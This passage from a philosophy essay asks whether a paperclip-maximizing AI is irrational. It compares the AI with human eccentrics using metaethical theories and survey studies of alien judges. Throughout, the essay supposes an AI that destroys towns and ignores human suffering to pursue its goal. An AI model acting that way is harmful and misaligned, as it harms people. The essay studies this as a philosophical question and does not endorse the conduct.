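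Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He also admits that his argument may not apply to a machine with a simple, exact goal. If the designers specified the paperclips' alloy, shape and range of sizes, and this was enough to get a superintelligence going, the machine would have nothing left to work out about its goal. The maximizer in the parity argument can have a goal like that, and then it has no reason to ask what anyone wanted paperclips for.

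The grass-counter can have the same problem. He may not know whether clover counts, or a blade cut in two. If he has to settle this by making his aims coherent, then by Petersen's argument he might move towards other people's goals too, though he has no designers to start from. The argument doesn't reach a grass-counter with an exact definition of a blade, just as it doesn't reach a machine with an exactly defined goal.

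### Reasons that only humans have

The theories so far concern agents in general, so they don't easily distinguish one coherent agent from another. A subjectivist might do better with exapologist's version of constructivism, which bases an agent's reasons on the values of its species. Humans value company, so the grass-counter might have a reason to look for it, even if nothing in his own outlook would lead him to do so.

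Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, explains in more detail how such reasons could work, although his account concerns upbringing and bodies, not species. One of his examples is Igor, a man from an honour culture who challenges someone to a duel for insulting him. Igor values his honour, but a duel isn't strictly the only way to keep it, since he could humiliate the man cleverly or persuade everybody that duelling is silly. Street's theory therefore has difficulty explaining why he has a reason to issue a challenge. Walden answers that Igor's upbringing has removed the alternatives from consideration, and that a challenge is necessary given the options that remain.

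Walden compares this kind of upbringing with learning the grammar of a language. Grammar shapes how you say things without determining what you say, and you can't change it at will. Our bodies have a similar influence. When Igor wants a sip of tea, it doesn't occur to him to teleport it into his mouth. Walden thinks these background features help determine which reasons follow from a person's values. Someone brought up to keep promises and not to steal may have no reason to commit a petty theft, even if she has no particular feelings about property.

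If the grass-counter grew up in an ordinary town, he may have no reason to climb over his neighbours' fences to get at their lawns, though this doesn't rule out counting grass elsewhere. But Walden admits that the effects of such an upbringing aren't permanent. Professional burglars can train themselves out of them, and a strong enough desire can override them. An eccentric with enough training would be free of them too.

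The paperclip maximizer may never have had such an upbringing, and its body or bodies are very different from a person's. Nothing has taught it to treat other people's houses as off limits. Developers could perhaps train some of this into a machine, but the maximizer, by stipulation, cares only about paperclips. So we might criticize the man for ignoring a reason he has when he tramples a flower bed on his way to a lawn, but the machine isn't ignoring any reason it has when it seeks to use the whole street as raw material.

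The same thing happens if an agent's reasons depend on its species. A human who ignores friendship fails to respond to a reason he has as a human being, but the maximizer isn't human, so it doesn't have that reason. This theory is therefore more likely to lead the subjectivist to reject the man and accept the machine, which is the opposite of what he wanted.

She could try assigning the machine to a kind of its own and judging it by that kind's standard. Aristotelians, who judge living things by the nature of their kind, might do something similar. But if a kind's basic values set the standard, the machine would meet the standard of a kind made up of paperclip maximizers. Suppose instead that a factory makes a thousand helpful office assistants and one of them comes out as a maximizer by mistake. Perhaps we could criticize that one for failing to value what its kind values. But if somebody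 then made a million copies of it, they might count as a new kind, and the criticism would no longer apply. It is hard to believe that copying an irrational agent could stop it from being irrational.

The table sets out what each theory implies if we accept its argument.

| Theory | Grass-counter | Paperclip maximizer | What could separate them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korsgaard | May count if he values other people | Is mistaken, if it can reflect | Respect for others, or the ability to reflect |
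| Smith, early version | Has the reasons that all ideal agents would agree on | Has the same reasons | Whether his aim fits with what they agree on |
| Smith, later version | May count if he puts others' rational capacities first | Falls far short of an ideal agent | Willingness to help and not interfere |
| Schroeder | Has any reason that every desire would explain | Has the same reasons | The number of things each wants |
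| Petersen | Has reasoning to do if his aim is vague | Has reasoning to do if its aim is vague | How exact the aim is, and having designers |
| Walden | Has reasons that depend on his upbringing and body | Lacks those reasons | Upbringing and body |
| Species-indexed constructivism | Has the reasons that humans share | Lacks those reasons | Membership of the species |

On Korsgaard's theory or Smith's later one, a subjectivist can accept a considerate grass-counter as rational and reject a maximizer that destroys the world. But because both theories apply the same standard to humans and machines, she would also have to reject a man who flattened towns to make room for lawns, and accept a machine that made paperclips without harming anyone. She would have to reject the coherent Caligula too, so she can't use either theory if she thinks every coherent human eccentric is rational. None of the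 other theories gives her a way to call the maximizer irrational without saying the same of Caligula.

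## Is the objectivist's case weaker when the agent is not human?

A subjectivist who wants to criticize the paperclip maximizer has to find grounds in the machine's own outlook or in the nature of agency. An objectivist needs neither and can say that both the grass-counter and the machine ignore things that matter. But most of the objectivists' examples are about people, and the most convincing ones are often about a person's own pain. Those examples may show much less about an agent that can't feel pain.

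### Whose agony?

Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, sets out what he calls Parfit's Agony Argument, where "agony" means an experience that is bad through and through and brings no benefit. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
2. If subjectivism is true, our reasons depend on what we want now.
3. So a man who doesn't now care about his future agony has no reason now to want to avoid it, or to do anything about it.
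4. That is false, so subjectivism is false.

David Sobel replies that subjectivists can add the principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help your later self get it. When the agony comes, the man will want it to stop, so he has a reason now to prevent it. Chappell answers that this principle at best gives the man a reason to *act*, not a reason to *want* to avoid agony. Chappell also objects that, under the principle, a later desire to count blades of grass would matter just as much as an equally strong desire for the agony to stop.

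This dispute is irrelevant to a machine that feels nothing, because no later version of it will beg for anything to stop. Other examples about a person's own good fail in the same way. Kantymir explains that Parfit thought the risk of cancer gives people a reason not to smoke even if they don't care about living long. The closest equivalent for the maximizer might be wear on its circuits, and it is hard to see why that should matter apart from its effect on the supply of paperclips.

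Suppose a paperclip maximizer feels agony whenever it works near a furnace. It knows this, but cares about the agony only because screaming slows production. The Agony Argument applies to this machine just as it applies to a human. So the argument is weaker only against agents that can't suffer, whether or not they are human.

The objectivist still has two complaints against the unfeeling machine: that paperclips aren't worth wanting for their own sake, and that the machine ignores everyone else's suffering.

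### Parsley on the moon

Parfit (1984) wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring, and even more irrational to desire something worth avoiding. The maximizer seems easy to criticize on this view, because paperclips are worth having for holding papers together, and the machine doesn't want them for that.

Parfit was lenient about odd desires, though. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, simply because he likes the idea, and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Parfit called this an excellent whim. He also held that the likes and dislikes involved in physical pleasure and pain, such as loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk, can't be irrational. He would probably have been just as lenient with a man who enjoys counting grass. The unfeeling machine neither enjoys its paperclips nor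 finds the idea of them charming.

We can test how serious this complaint is by imagining the maximizer on a lifeless planet that nobody will ever visit, where it makes paperclips for a billion years and harms no one. If paperclips are worthless, this work is pointless, but it isn't obvious what the machine should do instead. A man who counted pebbles on a desert island without enjoying it could do something he enjoys, such as swimming, but the machine wouldn't enjoy anything. Objectivists who think that knowledge or beauty is worth pursuing for its own sake can still say that the machine is wasting its time, while those who think that only the lives of feeling creatures matter have to say that it has nothing better to do.

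The objection about worthless aims is weaker against this machine than against the man, at least on views that tie value to feeling. The usual maximizer seems so badly mistaken because people live on its planet.

### Does the maximizer draw an arbitrary line?

Parfit thought the clearest cases of irrational concern involve arbitrary lines. Besides the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, he imagined a man who cares equally about the next twelve months and half as much about every month after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Each week of the later pain is just as bad, and he discounts it only because it is more than twelve months away.

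The standard paperclip maximizer values a paperclip equally whether it is made in Ohio or on Mars, today or next century. Most people care more about the near future than the distant future, so in this respect the maximizer is less arbitrary than we are. We could, however, build an arbitrary version, such as one that ignored any paperclip made on a Tuesday.

The machine counts a gram of steel wire if it is bent into a paperclip but not if it is bent into a staple. Someone might object to this line, but it follows a difference in the things themselves and not merely in their position. More importantly, the machine never cared about staples, just as the grass-counter never cared about clover, whereas the Tuesday man minds pain on the other six days and so treats some pains differently from others that he admits are no worse.

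Chappell points out that a subjectivist can accept the complaint about arbitrary lines, because it concerns which desires go together. The Tuesday man could meet it by ceasing to care about agony on any day of the week. Chappell says that this might only make him "more consistently irrational". That seems right if agony gives everyone reasons, but then the man's deeper problem was his failure to respond to agony, rather than the arbitrary line. The maximizer is already consistent, so an objectivist has to object directly that it fails to respond to agony, which for an unfeeling machine means the agony of others.

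### "Deplorable" or irrational?

Surprisingly, then, Parfit was unsure whether complete indifference to other people, including their suffering, is open to rational criticism at all. Having no concern for others, he wrote, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". He noted that "irrational" is usually a very strong charge, like "wicked", but said he would use it more broadly to mean "open to rational criticism".

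His theory allowed for the claim that everyone is rationally required to care about morality and about other people's needs, but he left the claim open because it was controversial. He also treated "What is right?" and "What is rational?" as separate questions, and remarked that we now doubt whether reason requires us to act morally.

Parfit suggested that we may reject a theory if it implies that someone who prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger would be rational to set off a Doomsday Machine. This case is very close to the maximizer's. But the man with the Doomsday Machine would be killing himself and anyone he loves, while the maximizer loves nobody and has no well-being to lose. It is hard to tell how much this difference affects our reaction to him.

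In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) argued that facts give us reasons, but whether we are rational depends on our beliefs. A hotel guest who wrongly thinks the building is burning may be rational to jump into a canal, even though he has no reason to. When we know all the relevant facts, what we have most reason to do is also what it is most rational to do. The maximizer knows the facts, so if the suffering it causes gives it most reason to stop, it is irrational on this account to carry on.

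Whether the suffering gives the machine most reason to stop may depend on how far an agent can favor some people over others. Parfit said that most theories of his kind don't require people to be impartial. They allow that what is most worth achieving may be the well-being of certain people, such as ourselves and those we love. This could weaken or strengthen the case that the machine should stop. If all its reasons had to come from its own good or from people close to it, it would have none. But if strangers' suffering always gives an agent some reason to help, and people may often put their own lives and families first, the machine has less of an excuse than we do, because it has no life or family to put first.

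Other objectivists use "irrational" more narrowly. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), applied it to people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgments about what they have reason to do. In this sense, neither Caligula nor the maximizer is irrational, though both may have decisive reasons to stop. Scanlon and a subjectivist could both say that the machine isn't irrational and still disagree about whether it is failing to respond to reasons. The parity argument needs a broader sense of the word that includes every such failure, and in that sense Scanlon would disagree with the subjectivist about whether the machine is irrational.

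### Can a reason apply to something that doesn't care?

An objectivist can say that reasons apply to any agent able to grasp them. A falling rock has no reason to change course because it can't grasp anything. The maximizer can work out exactly who will suffer if it clears a city, and it could leave the city alone. We already think about reasons for belief in this way. Fresh footprints in the snow give anyone who understands footprints a reason to think that somebody has walked past, whatever their species and whether or not they care.

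A critic may doubt that the machine really grasps what is bad about suffering. It can predict when people will scream, but if it has never felt pain, it may not know what pain is like. That doesn't seem to be enough of an excuse. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they still have a reason not to break other people's fingers. They can learn from the rest of us that it is awful. So can the machine. (Some realists go further and predict that a superintelligence would see this and give up its goal.)

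The objectivist should also expect our reactions to be less reliable when the agent is not human. If we picture the maximizer as a flood or a runaway factory, we will not feel inclined to accuse it of a mistake. A weaker reaction might then show only that we have failed to imagine an agent. Surveys can test whether people react less strongly to the maximizer than to human eccentrics, but not whether they are right to do so.

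Our difficulty imagining the maximizer's mind may make our intuitions unreliable whether they excuse it or condemn it. The objectivist can avoid much of this problem by starting with the victims. They are human beings in ordinary pain, which we understand as well as we understand the pain of Caligula's victims. If their pain is a reason for anyone to stop causing it, we don't need to know what it is like to be the machine to know that it has this reason. But understanding the victims' pain gives us much less help in judging whether the machine's failure to respond to that reason is a failure of *rationality*.

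### Judging agents by their kind

Aristotelians also believe in standards that don't depend on what an agent wants, but they don't apply the same standard to every agent. Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that we judge living things by how their kind lives and what it needs. Oaks need deep roots, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the others but won't join the hunt is defective too.

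Foot drew on Michael Thompson, who stressed that such claims about a kind aren't statistics. "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true even though most mayflies die before they can breed. Similarly, the standard for human beings doesn't depend on what most humans do or want.

Human beings rely on each other's help and promises, so Foot concluded that someone who sees no reason to keep a promise is defective in practical reason. She denied that morality must first be justified by some more neutral standard, such as satisfying desires. Caligula does badly by her standard. But Foot also accepted that human lives can be good in different ways. She thought that choosing not to have children needn't be a defect, for example, even though humans as a kind reproduce. A grass-counter who kept his promises and helped his neighbours might therefore meet her standard, but Heathwood's man would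 not, because he cares about nothing except counting.

The paperclip maximizer doesn't belong to any living kind, so Foot's standard doesn't apply to it. We can still judge it as an artefact, by whether it does what its makers wanted. If they wanted something other than as many paperclips as possible, it is faulty, but that doesn't necessarily make it an agent that reasons badly. So on Foot's view, the extreme human eccentric is defective in practical reason and the machine isn't.

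John McDowell raised a problem for this sort of view in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995). He imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It can now step back from its urge to hunt with the pack and ask why it should bother. Telling the wolf that wolves need to cooperate doesn't help, because it can accept this and still wonder whether to lie in the shade and eat what the others bring down. In the same way, the grass-counter can agree that human beings need friends and still ask why *he* should look for any.

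If the wolf's question is a good one, then belonging to a kind doesn't by itself give an agent reasons, and we lose the grounds for judging the man more harshly than the machine. Foot could reply that the question assumes the neutral standard she rejects. McDowell answered that people with the right upbringing learn to see reasons that are really there. Someone without it might need something more like a conversion than an argument, and McDowell didn't think that missing the reasons had to make him irrational. The maximizer had no such upbringing, so a follower of McDowell could say that it misses some reasons without calling it irrational.

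Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, discusses Bernard Williams's story of aliens who are smarter and better than us and who decide that the universe would be improved by our removal. Williams thought that we could resist them out of loyalty to our species, without believing that the universe was on our side. People could fight a paperclip maximizer for the same reason, without having to show that it had made a mistake. Julian Savulescu, whose criticisms Grau discusses, replied that we can appeal to the badness of suffering without supposing any cosmic order. This is the reply an objectivist needs, because suffering is no less bad when a machine causes it.

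### The moral lottery

Objectivists need to explain how they know that suffering matters and paperclips don't, since the maximizer could be just as confident of the opposite. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that they have no good explanation. If natural selection shaped our values without regard to independent truths about value, then most of those values are probably wrong. If objectivists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp such truths, they are making a scientific claim. Street thinks it is a bad one, because we don't need truths about value to explain why creatures that cared for their young left more descendants than creatures that attacked them.

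*Knowing What Matters* (Chappell 2012) quotes a later manuscript in which Street compares the objectivist to someone who insists, before hearing the result, that she has won the New York Lottery. There are countless coherent outlooks, including those of Caligula and the grass-counter, and the objectivist thinks nearly all of them are wrong. Street argues that since she has no independent evidence that hers is one of the few correct ones, she should conclude that it is probably wrong too.

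Chappell replies that the comparison depends on the odds. Each ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery has a one-in-a-million chance because of how the draw works, but no draw decided whether pain is bad. He thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad than good, and that it is coherent to think so before looking at any evidence about where our beliefs came from. He admits that this won't persuade a sceptic, and aims only to show that an objectivist can keep her view without contradicting herself.

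Chappell suggests that we judge the reliability of aliens by what they value. Aliens who are sympathetic and want others to do well are on the right track, whatever made them that way, while aliens who enjoy gratuitous torture are not. We may also be able to say which histories tend to produce good values. Sympathy seems more likely in social animals that gain a lot from cooperating and have to look after their young. A machine whose developers rewarded it only for making paperclips has no such history, so the objectivist can explain how it went wrong. The maximizer could give a similar explanation of how *we* went wrong, since our evolution didn't reward us for valuing paperclips. This wouldn't trouble Chappell, because he thinks the correct view would have the same structure as its mistaken rivals and would differ only in its account of what is valuable.

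Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues that the hardest part of Street's challenge is the old problem that we can't justify relying on our most basic faculties without using them. He thinks evolution adds little to this problem and that Street's own theory faces it too. If he is right, a machine with a different history doesn't make the problem much worse.

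Actually building maximizers would give us no new evidence about whether pain is bad. Suppose there are ten people, each with a different coherent outlook, and exactly one of them is right. If engineers then build 990 identical maximizers, the proportion of minds that are right falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. But Street's argument was already about possible outlooks, and the maximizer's outlook was possible before anybody built it.

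The objectivist's case might be weaker if the machines were independent inquirers. Suppose a thousand teams each trained a machine in a different way, without rewarding any particular view about ethics, and nearly all the machines concluded after careful thought that suffering doesn't matter. An objectivist should find that worrying. But 990 copies of one machine, whose training fixed its aim from the start, would probably add little to the evidence from a single copy, because they didn't reach their view independently.

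How a belief came about therefore seems to matter at least sometimes. Parfit and Chappell disagreed about this. Parfit tried to show that evolution didn't produce most of our normative beliefs. Chappell thought this was irrelevant, because some other cause unrelated to moral truth must have produced them instead. In a reply quoted in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Parfit objected to making a single assumption about "all possible causes of our normative beliefs".

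Chappell's answer to the lottery works best for beliefs we are extremely sure of, such as the belief that agony is bad. Few people are nearly as sure that it is *irrational* for an agent that has never felt anything to ignore other people's agony. An objectivist can remain confident that agony is bad and still be quite unsure whether such an agent is irrational.

### Does the machine disagree with us at all?

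So far we have assumed that the maximizer and its critics disagree about what it ought to do, but they may be using different concepts. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks whether there could be words that guide action and criticism just as ours do, but are true of different things. In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* (2018), McPherson explains the idea with a community that has the word "good\*". When we tell one of its members that what he did wasn't good, he shrugs and correctly replies that it was good\*.

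Suppose the maximizer has a concept, ought\*, that guides its choices as "ought" guides ours but is true of whatever produces the most paperclips. If we tell it that it ought not to clear the city, it can reply that it ought\* to, and both statements are true. It can answer each of our other criticisms in the same way. McPherson calls this an alarming symmetry. The symmetry can arise even if there are objective truths about what we ought to do and we know nearly all of them.

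On some theories of meaning, the objectivist has a stronger case against the human eccentric than against the machine. In one theory McPherson describes, a word refers to whatever causally regulates its use in the speaker's community, as H₂O regulates our use of "water". The grass-counter learned the word "ought" from his parents and neighbours. So when he says he ought to do nothing but count grass, he is using our concept, and if the objectivist is right, what he says is false. The maximizer's concept, ought\*, may have formed in training, where only the number of paperclips regulated it. If so, its judgment that it ought\* to clear the city is true.

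A machine trained on human writing would presumably learn our word "ought" as well. It might agree that it ought to leave the city alone, and clear it anyway. We would call a person who did this weak-willed, because his action conflicts with his own judgment. The machine has no such conflict if it uses "ought" only to describe our standards, as an atheist might say what counts as a sin. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that if knowing what we ought to do is just knowing a fact, it doesn't settle what to do, even for us.

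Eklund thinks ambitious realists have to rule out concepts like ought\*. They could do this if the role a concept plays in guiding action determined what the concept applies to, much as the rules for using "and" seem to determine its meaning. The machine would then have the same concept as we do, and its judgments about what it ought to do would be false.

McPherson doubts that this would give realists what they want, which is for reality to favour some ways of acting over others. We could invent a word that follows the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" afterwards. Its rules would fix its meaning, but nobody thinks that reality favours using it. He thinks that realists can instead allow rival concepts and claim that reality favours one of them. A realist then has to say that the question of what to do is unlike chess, where different versions have different legal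 moves and there is no further question about which moves are *really* legal.

An objectivist doesn't have to settle this to say that the machine ignores a reason. People's suffering could count in favour of stopping even if the machine had no word for "counting in favour", just as smoke can be a sign of fire to someone with no word for "sign". But in that case she could not say that the machine has false beliefs about what it ought to do.

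The objectivist might even prefer to say that the machine lacks our concept of a reason. In *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?* (2016), Mark Schroeder complains that Parfit had to show that everyone who seemed to disagree with him either lacked the right concepts or didn't really accept their own views. This is hard to believe about other philosophers but quite plausible about a paperclip maximizer. If the machine has no beliefs about reasons in our sense, its commitment to making paperclips is no evidence against our belief that suffering matters.

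## How do people judge minds with alien goals?

Nobody seems to have published a survey on whether the paperclip maximizer is irrational, but two groups of researchers have asked people about a very similar alien.

### The Pentars

In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York to think about two acts. In one, a man kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, a man buys an expensive knife and tests it by stabbing a stranger in the street. The students imagined that a classmate thought the act was morally wrong and somebody else thought it was permissible. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of these two people must be mistaken.

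The other judge varied between students. Some read about Sam, an ordinary student at their own college who likes watching football. Others read about a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazon tribe with a traditional warrior culture. The rest read about a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The Pentar is more or less Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, with pentagons in place of paperclips.

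Average agreement was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average the students leaned towards saying that the Pentar and their classmate could both be right about Horace. (They varied a lot, though, and plenty of them thought that somebody had to be wrong even in the Pentar's case.)

The same pattern appeared more weakly among 151 students in Singapore. The identity of the other judge accounted for about 4% of the variation in their answers, compared with 16% in New York.

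The researchers also gave all three cases together to 61 students in Charleston, South Carolina. People who see cases side by side tend to correct differences in their judgments that they regard as bias. The students' averages still differed (5.2, 4.3 and 3.7), so they apparently thought it was right to treat the three judges differently.

To check whether some students would say that anyone can be right about anything, Sarkissian and colleagues asked 88 students at Duke University about disagreements with a Mamilon. Some were moral, such as whether it was wrong to rob the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, and others were factual, such as whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. The students' agreement that somebody must be wrong averaged 3.3 for the moral disagreements and 5.5 for the factual ones.

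The researchers concluded that people move towards relativism as they consider ways of life increasingly unlike their own. Relativism here means that a moral claim can be correct by one group's standards and incorrect by another's. If ordinary intuitions work that way, an objectivist can't rely on them to support her claim that a paperclip maximizer is mistaken.

### Did the alien know what had happened?

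Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected a simpler explanation. People who read that a Pentar sees nothing wrong with the stabbing may assume it has misunderstood what happened, perhaps thinking that the victim agreed to be stabbed or did something to deserve it. In that case the classmate and the Pentar are judging different acts, and each could be right about the one they have in mind.

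They repeated the experiment with 615 American adults, who read that the Pentars feel no pleasure or pain, spend their lives reshaping objects into perfect pentagons, and kill one another whenever this helps. The averages followed the same order as before, but this time the Pentar's was slightly above the midpoint.

| Agreement that at least one judge must be wrong (1 to 7) | Fellow student | Tribe member | Pentar |
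| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, 223 students in New York | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, 61 students who saw all three cases | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sousa and colleagues, 615 American adults | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The researchers then asked people what they had assumed, including whether the other judge understood that the victim didn't want to be hurt. Agreement averaged 5.7 for the fellow student, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. People even leaned towards agreeing that the Pentar thought the purpose of the killing was to make pentagons.

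Those who thought that the judge had understood the victim's wishes were also more likely to say that somebody must be wrong. But the Pentar's average, which was 1.5 points below the fellow student's, was still about 1.1 points below it after the researchers allowed for two of these assumptions. Other assumptions of the same kind might explain the remaining gap, or some people might really be relativists about Pentars. The questions about assumptions also came last, so some people may have decided that both judges could be right and only then looked for a reason.

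### Understanding pain without feeling it

In their second study, Sousa and colleagues rewrote the stories to leave less room for misunderstanding. The murdered child was now healthy, and the stabbing victim was innocent and unwilling. They asked 244 adults to choose one of three answers: only the human who condemns the act is correct, both judges are correct, or there is no truth of the matter.

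When the other judge was an American student, 82% said that only the critic was correct, compared with 74% for a Mamilon and 53% for a Pentar. The difference between the American and the Mamilon could easily be chance, but the drop for the Pentar was too large for that. But these Pentars still felt neither pleasure nor pain, and some people explained their answer by saying that such a creature couldn't tell right from wrong.

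The third study, with 238 adults, separated feeling pain from understanding why people mind it. One group read about a Pentar with a psychology like ours, which feels pain and understands that human beings hate being stabbed because it hurts. The second group's Pentar understands this but feels no pain. The third group's Pentar neither feels pain nor understands why people mind it. In the first group, 74% said that only the human critic was correct, compared with 70% in the second and 48% in the third.

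People were most lenient towards the alien that knew least, even though an alien that doesn't realize stabbing hurts has surely made a mistake. Sousa and colleagues think people took this alien to be judging a different act, one that causes no unwanted pain, and assumed it would agree with the human if somebody explained what had really happened.

A paperclip maximizer doesn't have that excuse, because it already knows how much people hate pain. It therefore resembles the Pentar that understands pain without feeling it, which people judged almost as strictly as the Pentar with a human psychology. This helps the objectivist, because it suggests that some of the reluctance to call an alien mistaken comes from imagining that the alien is ignorant.

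But the evidence that feeling makes little difference is weak. Each group had about 80 people, so the four-point gap between 74% and 70% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The people who did *not* side with the human alone also answered differently in the two groups. When the alien felt pain, 6% said that both judges were correct and 19% said that there was no truth of the matter. When the alien only understood pain, 23% said that both were correct and 7% said that there was no truth of the matter. This may be a sign that some people think an unfeeling creature can be right by its own standards, but only about eighteen people in one group and five in the other said that both judges were correct.

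### What nobody asked the participants

All these people were judging whether a moral opinion was correct, not whether anyone was irrational. Another experiment by Sarkissian and colleagues shows that people can answer these two questions differently. They told 90 Duke students about more disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon. Half the students rated whether at least one of the two beliefs must be incorrect, and the other half rated whether at least one of the two people must lack a good reason for their belief. For moral disagreements, the averages were 2.9 and 4.4. So the students were fairly willing to say that both beliefs could be correct, but less willing to say that both people had good reasons for them.

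The order was reversed for factual disagreements (4.7 and 3.0), perhaps because a man who lives in the rainforest has had little chance to read about Napoleon.

This is the closest any of the experiments came to addressing rationality, but it isn't very close. It left out the Pentars, and it concerned reasons to *believe* that an act is permissible, whereas the dispute about the paperclip maximizer is over reasons to *want* something.

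The Pentar is also only a spectator with an opinion about Horace killing the child. A paperclip maximizer would do the killing itself, and might have no opinion about whether killing is permissible. Sousa and colleagues ran two studies in which a Mamilon kills his own healthy child for being unattractive, in a tribe that accepts this. In these studies, 88% and 92% of people sided with an outsider who said the killing was wrong whatever the tribe thought. The Mamilon comes from a remote culture and acts on his own values, but he is still human.

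The most serious gap is that Sousa and colleagues mentioned the pentagons only in their first study. In the second and third, people learned what the alien could feel or understand, but not what it wanted. So the 70% figure is for an unfeeling alien with unknown goals. If people had also read that it wanted only pentagons, they might have found its moral opinions easier to dismiss, or they might have decided that human morality had nothing to do with such a creature. Neither team tested an alien that both wants only pentagons and fully understands human pain, which is the case we would most like to know about.

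### How firm are these judgments?

People's answers to such questions depend heavily on how researchers ask them. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) worried that people often confuse whether an act is wrong with whether its wrongness is objective. They explained the difference at length, tested whether participants had understood it, and discarded the answers of those who rushed or copied explanations from the internet. The remaining 117 of 172 participants took about 45 minutes on average. Jennifer Cole Wright had also worked on the Pentar experiments, which she and Pölzler now list among studies whose stories were unrealistic or humorous.

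Most of these people denied that there are objective moral truths. They did so in 77% of their answers about morality in general and 89% of their answers about particular issues, such as abortion and racial discrimination in hiring. Nobody consistently favoured objective moral truth. By contrast, 82% had sided only with the critic of a child-killer, but Pölzler and Wright didn't include anything as extreme as murder. They also offered more ways of denying objective truth than of accepting it, and their test for accepting it was stricter. People had to say that one of the two sides in a disagreement must be wrong even if the two came from different cultures, not just if they came from the same one. When the researchers removed the requirement about different cultures, the share of answers in favour of objective truth on particular issues rose from 11% to 40%.

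We therefore shouldn't read much into whether a majority of people say that an alien is mistaken, since different answer options could turn the majority into a minority. Comparisons between groups that answered the same question, such as those who read about the three kinds of Pentar, are more informative.

People may also adjust their answers to make a good impression. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues propose in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025) that saying "you could both be right" is a way to show tolerance of disagreement. They asked 352 Americans to answer as if they wanted to impress someone who disagreed with them about a moral issue, and then someone who agreed. People gave more relativist answers for the person who disagreed. When the other person disagreed, 67% thought seeming tolerant mattered more than seeming committed to their values, compared with 21% when the other person agreed.

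A student who says that a Pentar could be right might likewise be trying to seem open-minded about strangers. But in Moss and colleagues' larger study of 1,094 Americans, simply telling people that a future participant would evaluate their answers made no detectable difference. So people know how to adjust their answers for an audience, but probably not many do so in an anonymous survey. The researchers favored the explanation that people think the alien has misunderstood.

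### What people expect of a clever machine

Recent studies of artificial intelligence haven't asked whether a machine's goal is irrational, but they do show how people might misread the question.

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, 362 British adults read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, whose intelligence a scientific breakthrough raises from very low to extremely high. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Even so, participants expected the newly intelligent agent to care more than before about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. On a 7-point scale, ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI.

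People who make this inference won't readily accept the paperclip maximizer as described. When they are told that a brilliant machine wants only paperclips, they may assume that it also has some concern for humans, or that it has broken down. If they then call it irrational, they may be judging a different machine from the one described.

Myers and Everett also tested whether people infer intelligence from morality. When people read that an agent had very low morality, they rated it as less intelligent, and their ratings fell more for a human than for a machine. This is the nearest thing to evidence that people find a mistake more easily in Caligula than in a machine. But thinking someone is less intelligent isn't the same as thinking his aims are irrational, and people may find it easier to believe that a machine is both clever and immoral.

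People may also use "rational" to describe how an agent makes decisions rather than to judge its goals. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 adults rated how either a typical person or an AI makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average was 4.33 for the person and 8.35 for the AI. If asked whether a paperclip maximizer is rational, many of these people might say yes because they picture it calculating coldly. They might call Caligula irrational because they picture him in a rage, yet still think that both agents were equally wrong about what to want.

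### A more direct test

A better study would describe a man and a machine with the same aim. Both value paperclips for their own sake and want as many as possible, and both know all the facts, including how much people suffer when their town is destroyed. In some versions they work harmlessly in a desert, and in others they destroy towns. The researchers would also vary whether the agent enjoys its paperclips or feels nothing.

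People would then answer separate questions about whether the agent is good at getting what it wants, whether its aims fit together, whether it is morally bad, and whether it is making a mistake in caring only about paperclips or has some reason to care about other things. The last question matters most and should ideally come before anyone mentions the word "irrational". The researchers should also ask who made the mistake, because people might mean the programmers.

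Researchers would need to check what each participant had imagined. Someone who thinks the machine secretly wants to please its makers, or doesn't understand that people feel pain, is judging a different case. They would also need bigger groups. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 65%, for example, would require about 330 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in the study of the three Pentars.

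Finally, everyone would see the man and the machine side by side and could change their answers. If people judge the man more harshly at first, but the difference disappears among those who understood the story, then the leniency toward the machine probably came from failing to imagine it properly. If people still judge the two differently when they see them together, they are rejecting the second step of the parity argument, and the researchers should ask them which difference between the man and the machine they mean.

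## Would the verdict change what such a machine does?

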